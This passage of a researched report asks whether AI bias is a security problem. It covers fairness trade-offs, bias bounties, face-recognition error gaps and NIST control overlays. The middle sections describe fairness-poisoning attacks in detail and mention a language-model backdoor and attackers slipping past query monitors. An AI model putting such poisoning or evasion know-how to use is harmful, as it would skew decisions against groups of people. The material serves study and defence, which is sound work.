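The CERT definition of a vulnerability could bring the loan model within security. The definition depends on what an organisation's security policy forbids and, in the wording that Musser and colleagues adopt, doesn't mention an attacker. If the bank's security policy required good borrowers to have nearly the same chance of a loan whatever their group, the model would violate it. The security team could then give the problem an owner, a severity rating and a deadline, as it does for other flaws.

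This argument proves less than it seems to, because an organisation can write anything into a policy. If the bank added parking rules to its policy, a parking violation would become a security matter. The definition also describes a condition that makes a violation possible, such as an unlocked door, whereas the biased model's output is itself a violation in every batch of applications. Musser and colleagues don't appear to read the definition so broadly. In describing high-risk systems, they list bias and discrimination among "other negative properties", alongside vulnerabilities.

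A better argument starts from how bias arises. The workshop participants who compared AI flaws with bias meant that both come from data and design choices. The skin-cancer detector, for example, relied on rulers because of its training photographs. The bias in Amazon's recruiting tool also came from its training data. Kucenko, Dennler and He (2025) recount in *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* that Amazon trained the tool on past CVs, most of them from men. It came to favour terms common in men's CVs and penalise terms associated with women, and Amazon abandoned it. In both cases the model picked up a pattern that predicted the right answers in its training data.

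The other difficulties with AI flaws, such as costly retraining and disagreement about what counts as a flaw, apply to bias as well.

Given this resemblance, Musser and colleagues recommend that researchers who study attacks on AI consult those who study bias, because bias researchers have long examined how poor data, design choices and decisions about risk led to harmful failures. This recommendation doesn't imply that security teams should take over work on bias. The resemblance could even support the view that AI needs distinct controls. If flaws in models are more like bias than like buffer overflows, tools built for buffer overflows may not suit either model flaws or bias.

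### The case against

Algorithmic bias can cause harm without an attacker. The city of Rotterdam used an algorithm to predict welfare fraud, and Kucenko and colleagues report that it singled out young single mothers with limited Dutch for investigation. Some of them wrongly had their benefits cut. Most security controls make attacks harder to carry out or easier to detect, which would not have helped these women.

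Information security also covers accidents such as fires and deleted files, so the lack of an attacker doesn't rule out algorithmic bias as a security problem. But an accident interrupts normal operation, while a biased model may be working as its owner intended. Bogdan Kulynych, a computer scientist who won Twitter's contest for finding bias, told The Next Web (2021) that algorithmic harms often come from design rather than mistakes. For instance, an algorithm that spreads clickbait to keep people on a site doesn't necessarily have a "bug" that the company wants to fix.

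Another objection is that algorithmic bias often harms people outside the organisation whose assets security protects. A bank loses money and reputation when its customer database is stolen, but it may never learn that an applicant it refused would have been a good customer. The objection describes most companies' incentives well, but it is a weaker argument for excluding bias from security. NIST's catalogue includes harm to individuals as well as to organisations, and privacy controls already protect people who never chose to deal with the organisation that holds their data.

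Security teams' limited authority is a more practical obstacle. Musser and colleagues advise organisations running high-risk systems to ask whether using AI harms underrepresented groups. A security team can recommend taking a system offline because intruders are exploiting it, but it would rarely have the standing to tell the lending department that its product is unfair, or the expertise to say which kind of fairness the department should aim for.

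### Why a model can't satisfy every fairness criterion

Keep the bank's decisions as they were, but suppose now that 600 people in group A and only 300 in group B would repay.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would repay | 600 | 300 |
| Approved, would repay | 480 | 240 |
| Approved, would default | 120 | 60 |
| Good borrowers who get a loan | 80% | 80% |
| Approved borrowers who repay | 80% | 80% |
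| Would-be defaulters who get a loan | 30% | 8.6% |

The model now looks much fairer. In both groups, applicants who would repay are equally likely to be approved, and approved applicants are equally likely to repay. But applicants who would default are still 3.5 times as likely to get a loan in group A as in group B, so the equalized odds difference is still 0.21.

The bank can't close that gap while keeping the other two rates equal. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed why with a formula that links them. Let $p$ be the share of a group who would repay, $v$ the share of approved borrowers who repay, and $t$ the share of good borrowers who get a loan. The share of would-be defaulters who get a loan is then

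$$\frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-v}{v} \times t$$

For group A this is 1.5 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 0.30, and for group B it is 0.43 × 0.25 × 0.8, or about 0.086. Both groups have the same $v$ and $t$, so the whole difference comes from $p$. If the groups repay at different rates, the results can match only if every approved borrower repays or no good borrower gets a loan.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar result for models that give each person a score, in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). They considered three conditions:

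1. Scores mean what they appear to mean in each group, so that 70 percent of the people who score 0.7 repay. This property is called calibration.
2. People who would repay have the same average score, $y$, in both groups.
3. People who would default have the same average score, $x$, in both groups.

Calibration makes the scores in a group add up to the number of people in it who repay. The group's average score must therefore equal $p$, which gives one equation for each group:

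$$0.4x + 0.6y = 0.6 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.7x + 0.3y = 0.3$$

The only solution is $x = 0$ and $y = 1$. Every defaulter must score 0 and every good borrower 1, which is perfect prediction. If the two groups repaid at the same rate, the equations would be identical and many imperfect models could satisfy both.

Even perfect prediction would not satisfy statistical parity. A bank that could foresee every default would approve 600 people in group A and 300 in group B, leaving the original gap of 0.30. To approve 450 in each, it would have to refuse at least 150 people in group A who would repay and lend to at least 150 in group B who would not. The bank also cannot simply assume that repayment rates are independent of how lenders have treated each group. If lenders have long charged group B higher interest, for example, those charges may have caused some of the defaults.

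A security policy that demanded every kind of fairness would therefore be impossible to follow. Somebody has to choose which kind to require, and that depends on whether it is worse to refuse a good borrower or to lend to someone who will struggle to repay. Security training does not help answer that question, so security teams should not make the choice. Once the bank's managers have chosen a criterion and a limit, a security team could monitor and enforce the limit much as it does any other.

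### What developers do about bias

Chan and Tong sort methods for reducing bias by whether developers apply them before, during or after training. Before training, developers can collect more representative data or give some examples extra weight. These steps matter because ordinary training reduces the average error, which can be low even when a model often fails on a small group. If a minority makes up 5 percent of the data, a model that errs on 20 percent of minority examples and 2 percent of the rest has an average error of only 2.9 percent. Counting each minority example several times gives those errors more weight in the average, so training does more to reduce them.

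More data of the same kind doesn't help if the recorded answers are unfair. Amazon could have trained its tool on twice as many old CVs and ended up with much the same result. During training, developers can penalise differences between groups as well as mistakes. Reducing the differences this way usually means accepting more mistakes.

After training, they can adjust the output, for instance by lowering the score that applicants from group B need for a loan. If 600 people in each group would repay, and the bank now refuses 360 of those in group B, this could help many of the 360. But the bank would also approve more people who will default, and two applicants with the same score could get different decisions, which may itself count as discrimination.

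These methods are of little use without testing by group. The calculation is simple, but the bank has to know each applicant's group and have enough applicants in each. With 100 applicants per group, chance alone will seldom produce a gap in approval rates above 14 percentage points, so a gap of 30 points is strong evidence of a real difference. With 10 per group, a gap of 30 points could easily be due to chance. The smallest groups are therefore the hardest to protect by testing.

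An appeal lets a refused applicant ask a person to review the decision. Many participants in the 2022 workshop wanted developers of high-risk systems to disclose how they had traded fairness against other goals, partly so that people could seek a remedy. Appeals can correct individual decisions that no statistical test would single out, but only if applicants suspect a mistake. If a tenth of those 360 good borrowers appealed and all won, 324 would still be without a loan.

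Security teams could run the tests by group, which resemble the log reviews they already do. The rest of the work belongs to the people who collect data, train models and deal with applicants. Developers also have to decide to do this work, and Chan and Tong note that it has not been done for many models in use.

### Twitter's bias bounty

Many companies run bug bounties, in which they pay outsiders who report security flaws. Two articles in 2018 suggested doing the same for bias, and Twitter was the first company to try it.

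In September 2020, a user showed that Twitter's automatic cropping cut Barack Obama out of a picture that also included a white politician. The cropping relied on a saliency model, which predicts where people will look first in a picture. Twitter's own tests confirmed that the model's cropping was not equally fair to everyone, and the company began phasing it out in May 2021. It also released the code, and from 30 July to 6 August it offered $7,000 in prizes to people who found further harms.

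According to Twitter's *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge*, the hardest part was designing a scoring scheme, and the company drew on frameworks for assessing privacy and security risks. The scheme covered intentional harms, which someone causes with doctored pictures, and unintentional harms, which occur with ordinary pictures. Unintentional harms earned more points. For intentional harms, Kucenko and colleagues explain, the judges considered how much skill and effort an attack would take, as the CVSS does for software flaws. Unintentional harms have no attacker, so the judges considered how likely they were to happen instead. They also gave higher scores to harms that were more severe or affected more users.

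Counting users is reasonable for a software flaw, but the Algorithmic Justice League, a non-profit that studies harms from AI, objected that this approach discourages people from looking for biases against small groups, such as transgender people. The League also criticised Twitter for not publishing the winners' scores, which would have shown how the scheme worked in practice.

The contest drew over 30 entries in a week. Kulynych's winning entry altered faces and found that the model favoured slimmer, younger, lighter-skinned and more feminine ones. Other prize-winners showed that it rarely picked out people with white hair in group pictures, and that it favoured English over Arabic script in memes and emojis with lighter skin. In *Twitter’s algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward*, Kayser-Bril reports that a member of Twitter's ethics team said finding all this "would have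 taken us a year".

These results are good evidence that the security field's way of finding flaws also works for bias. However, the test was easy because Twitter risked little, having already published its own findings about the model and begun withdrawing it. The entries also suggested that the biases lay in the core of the model, which had often learned them from data on human eye movements. Twitter had no patch to issue and kept phasing out the cropping.

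Twitter borrowed the method from security but kept the challenge separate. In its announcement, Twitter (2021) said that its Information Security organisation was not running the challenge, and that any bias report sent to the existing security bounty would be closed as "Not Applicable".

### Paying for a repair

Globus-Harris and colleagues, in *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties* (2022), propose a contest in which each entry includes a repair. A participant submits a group $g$ on which the existing model $f$ performs badly, together with a model $h$ that does better on that group. The organisers test the claim on data that the participant hasn't seen. If it holds up, they patch the model:

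$$f_{\text{new}}(x) = \begin{cases} h(x) & \text{if } x \text{ belongs to } g \\ f(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the bank's model is wrong about 30 percent of 200 self-employed applicants, and someone submits a model that is wrong about 20 percent of them. The patch removes 20 errors without changing decisions about anyone else. If there are 2,000 applicants in all, the overall error rate falls by one percentage point. The reward can depend on the size of the group and the size of the improvement. Globus-Harris and colleagues prove that the process ends either with the most accurate model the data allow or with one that participants can't improve further.

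This is unusually close to how security teams patch software, and it weakens the claim that developers can't repair a model without risking new errors elsewhere. In a trial with 83 students, teams that combined their own analysis with automated searches did better than those that relied on algorithms alone.

The method repairs only bias that consists of avoidable mistakes. It can't correct for people missing from the data or for prejudice in the recorded answers, and it doesn't settle conflicts between fairness criteria. For example, even the most accurate possible loan model could approve group A at twice the rate of group B.

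### Why few companies followed Twitter

A few bias bounties followed. Kucenko and colleagues searched in November 2024 and found five programmes, all American, including Twitter's. In 2022, Bias Buccaneers, a non-profit founded by people who had run Twitter's contest, offered $16,000 for models that labelled faces accurately across skin tones, ages and genders. Kucenko and colleagues found no published results.

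In 2024 the US Department of Defense offered $24,000 for finding biases in a chatbot. The winner, Keith Hoodlet, who works in security, showed that the chatbot discriminated against pregnant women and tended to assume that senior officers were men. Bugcrowd, a company that runs bug bounties, now sells private bias tests in which security researchers earn more for severe findings. Both cases support the extension view, at least for discovering bias, because people with security skills found it through a process built for security flaws.

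Bounties have been less successful at involving the people whom bias harms. Most winners had quantitative backgrounds, often in AI, even in contests open to everyone. In one workshop on bias bounties, queer participants warned that taking part in a bounty could expose them to harmful content or reveal their sexuality against their will. They also saw a conflict of interest when a company judges reports about its own product. The Algorithmic Justice League's recommendations include welcoming people from outside computer science and guaranteeing some form of public disclosure, according to AIhub's *Bug bounties for algorithmic harms* (2022).

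The market research firm Forrester had expected several companies to launch bias bounties in 2022, mainly in financial services. As of late 2024, Twitter was still the only company known to have held one for its own AI system. A Forrester analyst told Communications of the ACM that companies feared trouble with regulators and damage to their reputations. A bounty can also reveal that a system needs to be rebuilt or withdrawn, either of which costs far more than a patch.

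Kayser-Bril gives a simpler, financial explanation. Companies pay over $10,000 on average for a security flaw, whereas the five winners of Twitter's bias bounty received an average of $1,400 and about 25 other entrants received nothing. Security flaws cost companies customers and can bring legal obligations, but the people harmed by bias are often not customers. In 2021, the agencies that enforced discrimination law also lacked the funds and skills to examine algorithms. Kayser-Bril concluded that bias bounties would not become common until regulators gave companies a reason to pay for them.

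Humane Intelligence, a non-profit led by Rumman Chowdhury, whose team ran Twitter's contest, has continued with its own series of contests. Zindi's *Bias Bounty Mapping Equity Challenge* (2026) announced one for August to October 2026, with $10,000 in prizes for measuring which American communities open map data covers poorly. Each entry receives a bias scorecard, but the organisers rank entries by accuracy alone.

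## Can bias be attacked, exploited or made worse by security measures?

The bank's loan model became biased without an attacker, but attackers can also bias a model deliberately. *Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks* (Mehrabi, Naveed and colleagues, 2020) suggests two possible motives: damaging a government agency's credibility by making its model look unfair, and profiting from skewed loan decisions.

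### Poisoning a model to make it unfair

Fairness poisoning is meant to make a model treat groups unequally, preferably with little loss of accuracy, whereas ordinary data poisoning is often meant to make the model less accurate. *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness* (Solans, Biggio and Castillo, 2020) presented the only earlier attack of this kind that Mehrabi and colleagues knew of.

Suppose an attacker wants the bank's model to favour group A over group B. The attacker takes a sample of applicants and labels them the opposite way, marking everyone in group B for approval (1) and everyone in group A for refusal (−1). The attacker then looks for a poisoned record $x_c$ that makes the trained model disagree with those labels as much as possible:

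$$\max_{x_c} \; \sum_{k \in B} L\big(f_{\theta^*}(x_k),\, 1\big) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{j \in A} L\big(f_{\theta^*}(x_j),\, -1\big)$$

Here $L$ measures error, $\theta^*$ is the set of parameters that training produces when $x_c$ is in the data, and $\lambda$ corrects for any difference in group size. A model that does badly on this sample refuses group B and approves group A. The attacker repeats the search for each poisoned record.

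Solans and colleagues tested the attack on artificial data and on the COMPAS dataset, which covers 6,167 offenders in Broward County, Florida, and records whether police rearrested each of them within two years. They mainly attacked logistic regression, a simple model that predicts from a weighted sum of a person's features. The attack increased unfairness in every setting, with a modest effect on accuracy when the attacker knew the model and its data. An attacker who had to practise on a substitute model did nearly as well until poisoned records exceeded about 20 percent. Above that, accuracy sometimes fell sharply enough for a defender to notice. The same poisoned records also worked against some other kinds of model but had less effect on decision trees.

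Mehrabi and colleagues' "anchoring" attack doesn't need gradients. The attacker picks a real person in group A whose record is labelled as refused, adds near-copies of that record labelled as approved, and does the reverse for group B. They tested the attack on COMPAS, German credit records and a survey of drug use, with gender as the group. A second attack, which uses gradients, damaged fairness more and let the attacker choose how much accuracy to sacrifice.

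Chan and Tong chose records more systematically. Their attack trains a stand-in model, finds people whom that model doesn't yet judge by group, adds copies of their records with the label the attacker wants, and repeats. They prove that with enough poisoned records, naive Bayes, a kind of model that combines the evidence from each feature separately, decides by group alone. Suppose the data contain 100 approved and 100 refused applicants from each group, so that group is no guide to approval. If the attacker adds 900 approved members of group A and 900 refused members of group B, group A makes up 1,000 of the 1,100 approvals but only 100 of the 1,100 refusals. Belonging to group A now multiplies an applicant's odds of approval by ten. With still more poisoned records, group outweighs everything else in the application.

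Chan and Tong tested four simple models on the same three datasets that Mehrabi and colleagues used. The table shows the results when they added one poisoned record for every real one. The first figure in each cell is the rise in the equalized odds difference, which can range from 0 to 1. The second is the fall in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Model | German credit | Drug use | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
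| Naive Bayes | +0.45, −41.0 | +0.83, −40.5 | +0.78, −41.9 |
| Logistic regression | +0.83, −23.5 | +0.83, −24.4 | +0.77, −28.1 |
| Decision tree | +0.77, −21.5 | +0.73, −20.5 | +0.78, −30.6 |
| Nearest neighbours | +0.32, −18.5 | +0.75, −24.9 | +0.16, −4.4 |

In four of the twelve cases, the gap between groups reached its maximum of 1. At this dose the attack isn't stealthy, although Chan and Tong describe it that way. Accuracy fell by more than 18 points in eleven cases, and anyone who counted the records would see that the dataset had doubled.

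The older anchoring attack, included for comparison, is a better example of stealth. At the same dose, one version widened the gap by 0.34 for logistic regression on COMPAS while lowering accuracy by only 0.3 points. It was unreliable, though, and slightly narrowed the gap for decision trees on all three datasets.

These experiments used simple models and at most a few thousand records, and the doses of poisoned data were large. The 250 documents that planted a backdoor in a language model were a tiny dose by comparison. This is probably because a backdoor has to affect only inputs that contain its trigger, while fairness poisoning has to change decisions about a large share of a group.

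### What an accuracy check misses

Suppose the bank's model initially treats groups A and B equally. Each group has 1,000 applicants, of whom 600 would repay. An attacker then poisons the model so that it approves more applicants from group A and fewer from group B.

| | Before, either group | After, group A | After, group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved, would repay | 480 | 540 | 420 |
| Approved, would default | 120 | 180 | 60 |
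| Mistakes | 240 | 240 | 240 |
| Accuracy | 76% | 76% | 76% |
| Approval rate | 60% | 72% | 48% |

Overall accuracy hasn't changed, so a monitor that checks for falling accuracy wouldn't raise an alarm. Measuring accuracy separately for each group wouldn't help either, because the model still makes 240 mistakes in each. But it now wrongly approves more people in group A and wrongly refuses more in group B. To find the problem, a tester would have to compare approval rates, or each kind of mistake, between the groups.

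Other existing controls would catch some of these attacks. Access restrictions and hashes stop an outsider from altering the bank's stored records, but not from submitting false ones through a normal channel, such as the online surveys that Solans and colleagues mention. Solans and colleagues also note that the attacker could be the developer, who has legitimate access. Filtering out unusual records is another standard precaution, but Mehrabi and colleagues designed their attacks to evade it by adjusting each poisoned record until it would pass an anomaly detector.

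Searching for duplicates might work better against the anchoring attack. In their experiments, Mehrabi and colleagues placed poisoned records as close as possible to the real ones they targeted, so a defender could look for clusters of nearly identical people with opposite outcomes. An attacker who knew about this check could spread the records out, but that would probably make the attack less effective.

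Testing by group is the most dependable of these checks because it measures the damage directly and doesn't rely on signs of the attack. It also works when the harm is unintended. Solans and colleagues point out that people who label data can produce the same effect by accident if they make systematic mistakes about one group. But conventional accuracy and integrity checks would not prompt a security team to run such a test.

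### Making an image filter sort people by ethnicity

An attacker can also exploit what a model has already learned, without changing its training data. In *Everyone's a little bit racist*, Cerreta and Costa (2026) took an image filter built to separate indecent or violent pictures from acceptable ones and made it sort faces by ethnicity, age and gender.

Their program searched for a pattern of changes in colour, brightness and shape to lay over every photograph. It kept the patterns that best made the filter label one group "unsafe" and the other "normal". The attack did not change the filter's training data or parameters. In effect, the attacker uses the owner's model as a different classifier. Cerreta and Costa compare the filter to a confused deputy, because it does work for somebody who is not entitled to request it.

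Three searches produced patterns that distinguished faces labelled black from faces labelled white with 73, 84 and 86 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Accuracy was between 64 and 66 percent for gender and for whether someone was over 25. Combining the three patterns for each task raised the best results to 87 percent for ethnicity, 69 percent for gender and 68 percent for age.

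"Bias" has a broad meaning in this work. Cerreta and Costa also got a handwritten-digit recognition model to distinguish the letter A from the letter B with 96 percent accuracy. The model had learned about shapes, which was useful for the new task, and had no demographic bias to exploit. Removing unfairness from a model would therefore not necessarily prevent the attack.

The filter's behaviour may still point to a real bias. In all 12 searches the researchers ran for ethnicity, the winning pattern made the filter label white faces "unsafe". They suggest that the indecent pictures in its training data may have shown mostly white people. They don't treat the result as proof, and it may be weaker evidence than it appears, because the scoring rule they describe sets in advance which group should get which answer.

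The method has practical drawbacks as an attack. Each search took about five hours on a single computer and up to 26 million queries. Cerreta and Costa seem to have run the filter on their own machine, where queries are free. On a service that allowed 100 queries a day, one account would need about 700 years to make that many. With 24,000 accounts, the number Anthropic accused distillers of using, it would take 11 days. An attacker also needs thousands of faces already labelled by group, and could use those to train an ordinary classifier directly. The main advantages of using someone else's filter would be that its owner pays for the computing and may get the blame.

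The claim that an outsider could do all this is also somewhat uncertain. The search selects which parts of a picture to alter using maps of what most affects the filter's output. Making these maps usually requires the model's gradients, which an outsider can't see. An attacker could make the maps with a substitute model or search without them, but the published results don't show how well that would work.

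Among existing controls, query limits and monitoring look most promising, because the search sends enormous numbers of similar images. Cerreta and Costa agree that these would make the search harder but didn't test them. Hiding the filter's confidence scores would probably help too, since the search relies on them. Cleaning the images wouldn't help, because shifting, blurring, compressing or brightening the altered pictures lowered accuracy by at most 2.1 percentage points.

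### Face recognition that protects some people less

A biased model can help an attacker who knows nothing about machine learning. Face recognition systems score how similar two pictures are and decide that they show the same person if the score exceeds a threshold. A false non-match locks out the right person, who can usually try again, but a false match gives someone else access.

Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers for NIST, using over 18 million images of 8.49 million people. False match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false non-match rates usually differed by a factor of less than three. False matches were most common among West African, East African and East Asian people and least common among Eastern Europeans. The false match rate for women was two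 to five times as high as for men, and rates were also higher for children and old people. Some algorithms developed in China had low false match rates for East Asian faces, which suggests that the faces used in training affect these rates.

More recent figures still show large gaps. In *Face Recognition*, a presentation on 26 June 2026, Grother (2026) gave results for a March 2023 algorithm, with the same threshold for everyone. The algorithm falsely matched about 1 in 16,000 pairs of different Polish men aged 20 to 35, compared with about 1 in 72 pairs of different Nigerian women over 65.

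Suppose a payment app uses this algorithm, and $n$ strangers of the same sex, age group and country as an account's owner each try to open the account once. If $f$ is the false match rate and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one gets in is

$$1 - (1 - f)^n$$

With 100 strangers, the chance is 0.6 percent for the Polish man's account and 75 percent for the Nigerian woman's. Locking the account after five failures, an old and effective control, reduces the chances to 0.03 and 6.8 percent. Both customers are much safer, but her risk is over 200 times his.

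A buyer who looks only at the overall false match rate won't see this. Suppose 1 percent of the app's customers belong to the worst-protected group, and everyone else has the same false match rate as the young Polish men. If one stranger from the account holder's own group tries to get into each account, the overall rate will be only about 1 in 5,000, but that 1 percent of customers will suffer about 69 percent of the break-ins.

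The industry replies that the ratios exaggerate the danger. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* cites a NIST example in which black women had ten times the false match rate of white men, but the higher rate was only 0.1 percent. It also argues that companies are less likely to sell products based on the worst algorithms. The reply is fair for that example, but a rate of 1 in 72, about 1.4 percent, is hard to dismiss as small.

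A better reason for caution is that strangers rarely try to get into someone's account with their own faces. Holding up a photograph of the owner is easier, and systems need separate defences against that. Grother and colleagues note that impostors almost never appear in some access-control systems. In those systems, the false match rate is a poor measure of actual break-ins.

False matches cause a different harm when police or shops search for a face in a database. The system then compares each face with many others, so small error rates add up. Grother gives an example with two groups. One has 20,000 people in the database and a false match rate of 1 in 100,000. The other has 80,000 people and a rate of 1 in 10 million. If the operator searches for 1,000 people from each group who are not in the database, the expected number of false matches is

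$$1{,}000 \times 20{,}000 \times 10^{-5} = 200 \quad \text{and} \quad 1{,}000 \times 80{,}000 \times 10^{-7} = 8$$

The smaller group accounts for 96 percent of the false matches. Here the victims are people the system mistakes for someone else. By March 2026, such mistakes had been linked to at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. US regulators banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using face recognition in its stores for five years, after finding more false matches in stores serving mainly Black and Asian communities.

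Face recognition is the clearest case in which bias is also a security flaw, because bias makes an access control weaker for some of the people it is supposed to protect. The main remedy, already part of existing practice, is to raise the match threshold until the worst-protected group is safe enough, but this locks out more legitimate users from every group. A better algorithm may avoid that problem. In 2019, several developers submitted database-search algorithms with no detectable gap in false matches between groups, and one of these, from NEC, was on many measures the most accurate that NIST had tested.

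An organisation can use either remedy only if it knows that the gap exists. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* makes this easier by listing the best and worst false match rates for each algorithm that compares pairs of faces, although its table was last updated in March 2025. Grother and colleagues advise owners to test their own algorithm on their own images. A standard acceptance test would reveal the gap only if it reported results by group rather than as a single average.

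### Security measures that add bias

Security measures can make a model less fair. For example, a filter may remove unusual records in case somebody has poisoned them. Suppose a dataset contains genuine records from 900 people in a majority and 100 in a minority. On some measure, the majority averages 0 and the minority averages 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A filter that discards every record more than 2 away from the majority's average removes about 5 percent of the majority and half of the minority. The minority's share of the data falls from 10 percent to about 5.5 percent.

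The filter could also miss poisoned records that look ordinary, which Mehrabi and colleagues' attacks are designed to produce. The organisation would then have lost genuine minority data without stopping the attack. Reviewing the discarded records by group would reveal the loss, and a person could then restore the genuine ones.

Differential privacy reduces accuracy more for small groups, but for a different reason. The model tends to make larger errors on unfamiliar examples, so these call for larger changes to it and are most affected by the cap on each example's influence. Suppose each of 950 majority examples would pull the parameters by 0.5 in one direction, and each of 50 minority examples would pull by 4 in another. The minority supplies 200 of the total pull of 675, or 30 percent. If the developer caps each pull at 1, the minority supplies only 50 out of 525, or less than 10 percent.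 The added noise then obscures the minority's weaker signal more easily. Mehrabi and colleagues cite a 2019 paper on this disparity by Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov, *Differential privacy has disparate impact on model accuracy*.

Adversarial training can also leave some groups less protected, because it improves only an average. For example, a model that resists attack on 70 percent of images from a group making up 90 percent of the data, and on 20 percent of images from the rest, has a robust accuracy of 65 percent. A developer could raise this to 67.5 percent by improving the larger group's result to 75 percent and letting the smaller group's fall to zero. Developers can avoid this by giving the smaller group more weight. Cerreta and Costa cite a study of facial attribute recognition by Zeng and colleagues (2023), which showed that attacks can make a model less fair and proposed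 robust training that takes fairness into account.

An existing security control could catch all of these side effects. In its catalogue, NIST already tells organisations to test updates before installing them, and a new privacy setting or a retrained model is an update. The test would have to compare the model's performance for each group before and after the change. A security team that checks only whether the new defence works and whether average accuracy is still acceptable would approve a model that had become worse for a minority.

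### Fairness measures that help attackers

Making a model fairer can also make it easier to attack. One common method gives extra weight to examples from a small group. In a dataset of 950 majority and 50 minority records, each minority record must count 19 times as much as a majority record for the two groups to have equal influence. An attacker who adds ten false records labelled as minority members then has as much influence as one who adds 190 false majority records. Cerreta and Costa cite a 2020 study by Chang and colleagues, which found that attackers could manipulate algorithms designed to be fair into producing biased results.

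To deal with this, the organisation could keep the weighting but check the origin of heavily weighted records more carefully, which is an ordinary precaution. That may be practical for 50 records even if it isn't for 950.

The evidence on privacy is mixed. Chang and Shokri found that fairness methods made membership inference more effective. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Fairness Interventions Come at the Cost of Privacy*, point out that this study mainly tested decision trees and used only one type of attack. They trained more than 400 neural networks on three collections of face photographs, with five fairness methods and up to six attacks.

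For existing attacks, however, they found that fairer models were harder to attack, partly because the fairness methods made the models less confident about most of their training examples, and membership inference relies on that confidence. The methods also removed some information about sensitive characteristics, which made it harder to infer a person's gender, for example. Tian and colleagues cite other work that deliberately uses fairness methods to defend against such inference. Fairness and privacy can therefore support each other, at least for models that choose between two answers.

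However, Tian and colleagues also devised an attack that compares the fairer model's answers with those of the biased model it replaced. The fairness method changes the scores of training examples differently from those of other data, which helps reveal who was in the training data. The attack was more effective than existing ones.

This matters when an organisation corrects a biased model but leaves the old version available. Withdrawing the old version, a routine security step, would stop new attackers from comparing the two, but it can't remove answers that somebody has already recorded.

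## Have standards and laws extended old controls or written new ones?

NIST has mostly adapted the catalogue of controls that security teams already use. ETSI, a European standards organisation, has published a separate security standard for AI, though many of its requirements are old controls. The European Union covers attacks and bias in the same law, but mostly in separate articles.

### NIST's five overlays

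On 14 August 2025 NIST released a concept paper proposing control overlays for AI, which would select and adjust controls from its existing catalogue. Pillitteri and Vassilev (2025) explained the reasons for this approach in a NIST webinar, *Learn about the New NIST SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI*. They expected the controls for AI to "largely be similar to those required for any type of software", which is close to the position of Lai and Spring at CISA. Many organisations also know the catalogue already. Most guidance on AI was very general, so they saw a need for something that assessors could apply consistently.

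NIST proposed five use cases:

1. Adapting and using generative AI, such as an assistant built on a language model
2. Using and fine-tuning predictive AI, which scores or forecasts
3. Using a single AI agent
4. Using several agents together
5. Developing AI systems

For each one, the method is to assess the risks AI brings, choose and adjust controls from the catalogue, and compare them with the organisation's existing controls. Pillitteri and Vassilev illustrated this with model poisoning, in which someone corrupts a model to plant a backdoor, introduce biases or make it perform badly. They listed eleven possible controls, all already in the catalogue, including least privilege, integrity checks and input validation. The last step was to ask which AI risks these controls would not address, but they did not answer that question.

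### What the predictive AI outline changes

In January 2026 NIST published an outline of the overlay for predictive AI, with two examples: a model that predicts equipment failures from sensor data and one that screens job candidates' CVs. NIST (2026) assumes that the organisation already has a security programme and the moderate baseline in place, so the overlay covers only what AI adds. An organisation that applied the overlay without the baseline would have large gaps in its ordinary security. NIST asked reviewers whether the assumption was sensible.

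The outline covers eleven controls. Five are already in the moderate baseline, and the overlay would add the other six. NIST changed none of the controls' requirements. It wrote new explanatory discussion for all eleven and, for one, filled in a blank that organisations would otherwise fill in themselves.

| Control | In the moderate baseline? | What stays the same | What NIST adjusts or adds |
|---|---|---|---|
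| Least privilege | Yes | Users and programs get only the access they need | The discussion suggests separate identities for training pipelines and for the services that run a model, each limited to specific data |
| Vulnerability scanning | Yes | The organisation scans for vulnerabilities at set times | NIST fills in the times: at deployment, after significant changes to the model or its pipeline, and at intervals based on risk |
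| Preventing exfiltration | No | The organisation stops information from leaving without authorisation | The overlay adds the control, and the discussion extends it to information that leaks through a model's normal use |
| Quality metrics | No | Developers define measures of quality and show that they have met them | The overlay adds the control, and the discussion suggests measuring resilience to known attacks |

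The change to least privilege is good evidence for the view that standards and laws have extended old controls. A training pipeline can misuse a shared account much as a person can, and the same remedy works for both. Scanning carries over to AI less completely, because a scanner can find an outdated library but would not normally find a backdoor that a model learned from 250 poisoned documents.

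The exfiltration control is the most interesting of the four because it requires new work under its old wording. An organisation would normally meet it by blocking unapproved connections and watching for unusual transfers. Neither measure stops someone from using a model's answers to copy it. To prevent that, the organisation would have to limit queries or make the answers less detailed.

In NIST's catalogue, organisations have to meet a control's requirement, while the discussion only explains the control. An organisation could therefore block the connections, do nothing about the model's answers and still claim to have the control in place. If NIST wants organisations to do the new work, putting that work in the requirement would be safer.

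NIST is also optimistic about real-time monitoring. It writes that automated methods identify attempts to poison or evade the model, but Feng found that attackers who adapted to recent query monitors could get past them nearly every time. An organisation can buy a monitor and satisfy the control without being able to detect a competent attacker.

NIST lists 48 further controls that the overlay might include, including differential privacy and input validation, again all from the existing catalogue. One candidate would restrict inputs to trusted sources and approved formats. That could work well for the factory's sensors, which the owner controls, but less well for a recruitment system, which has to accept CVs from strangers. NIST also invited reviewers to suggest controls that the catalogue lacks, so the finished overlay may contain some new ones.

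### The project's status in late 2026

NIST had planned to publish a full draft of the predictive AI overlay by the third fiscal quarter of 2026, which ended on 30 June, and to finish the series in 2027 if resources allowed. The project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, listed nothing later than the January outline as of its 20 October 2026 update.

That update renamed the project, previously called Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS), after an executive order of 29 September told federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". The five use cases are otherwise the same, and documents NIST had already issued keep their old wording.

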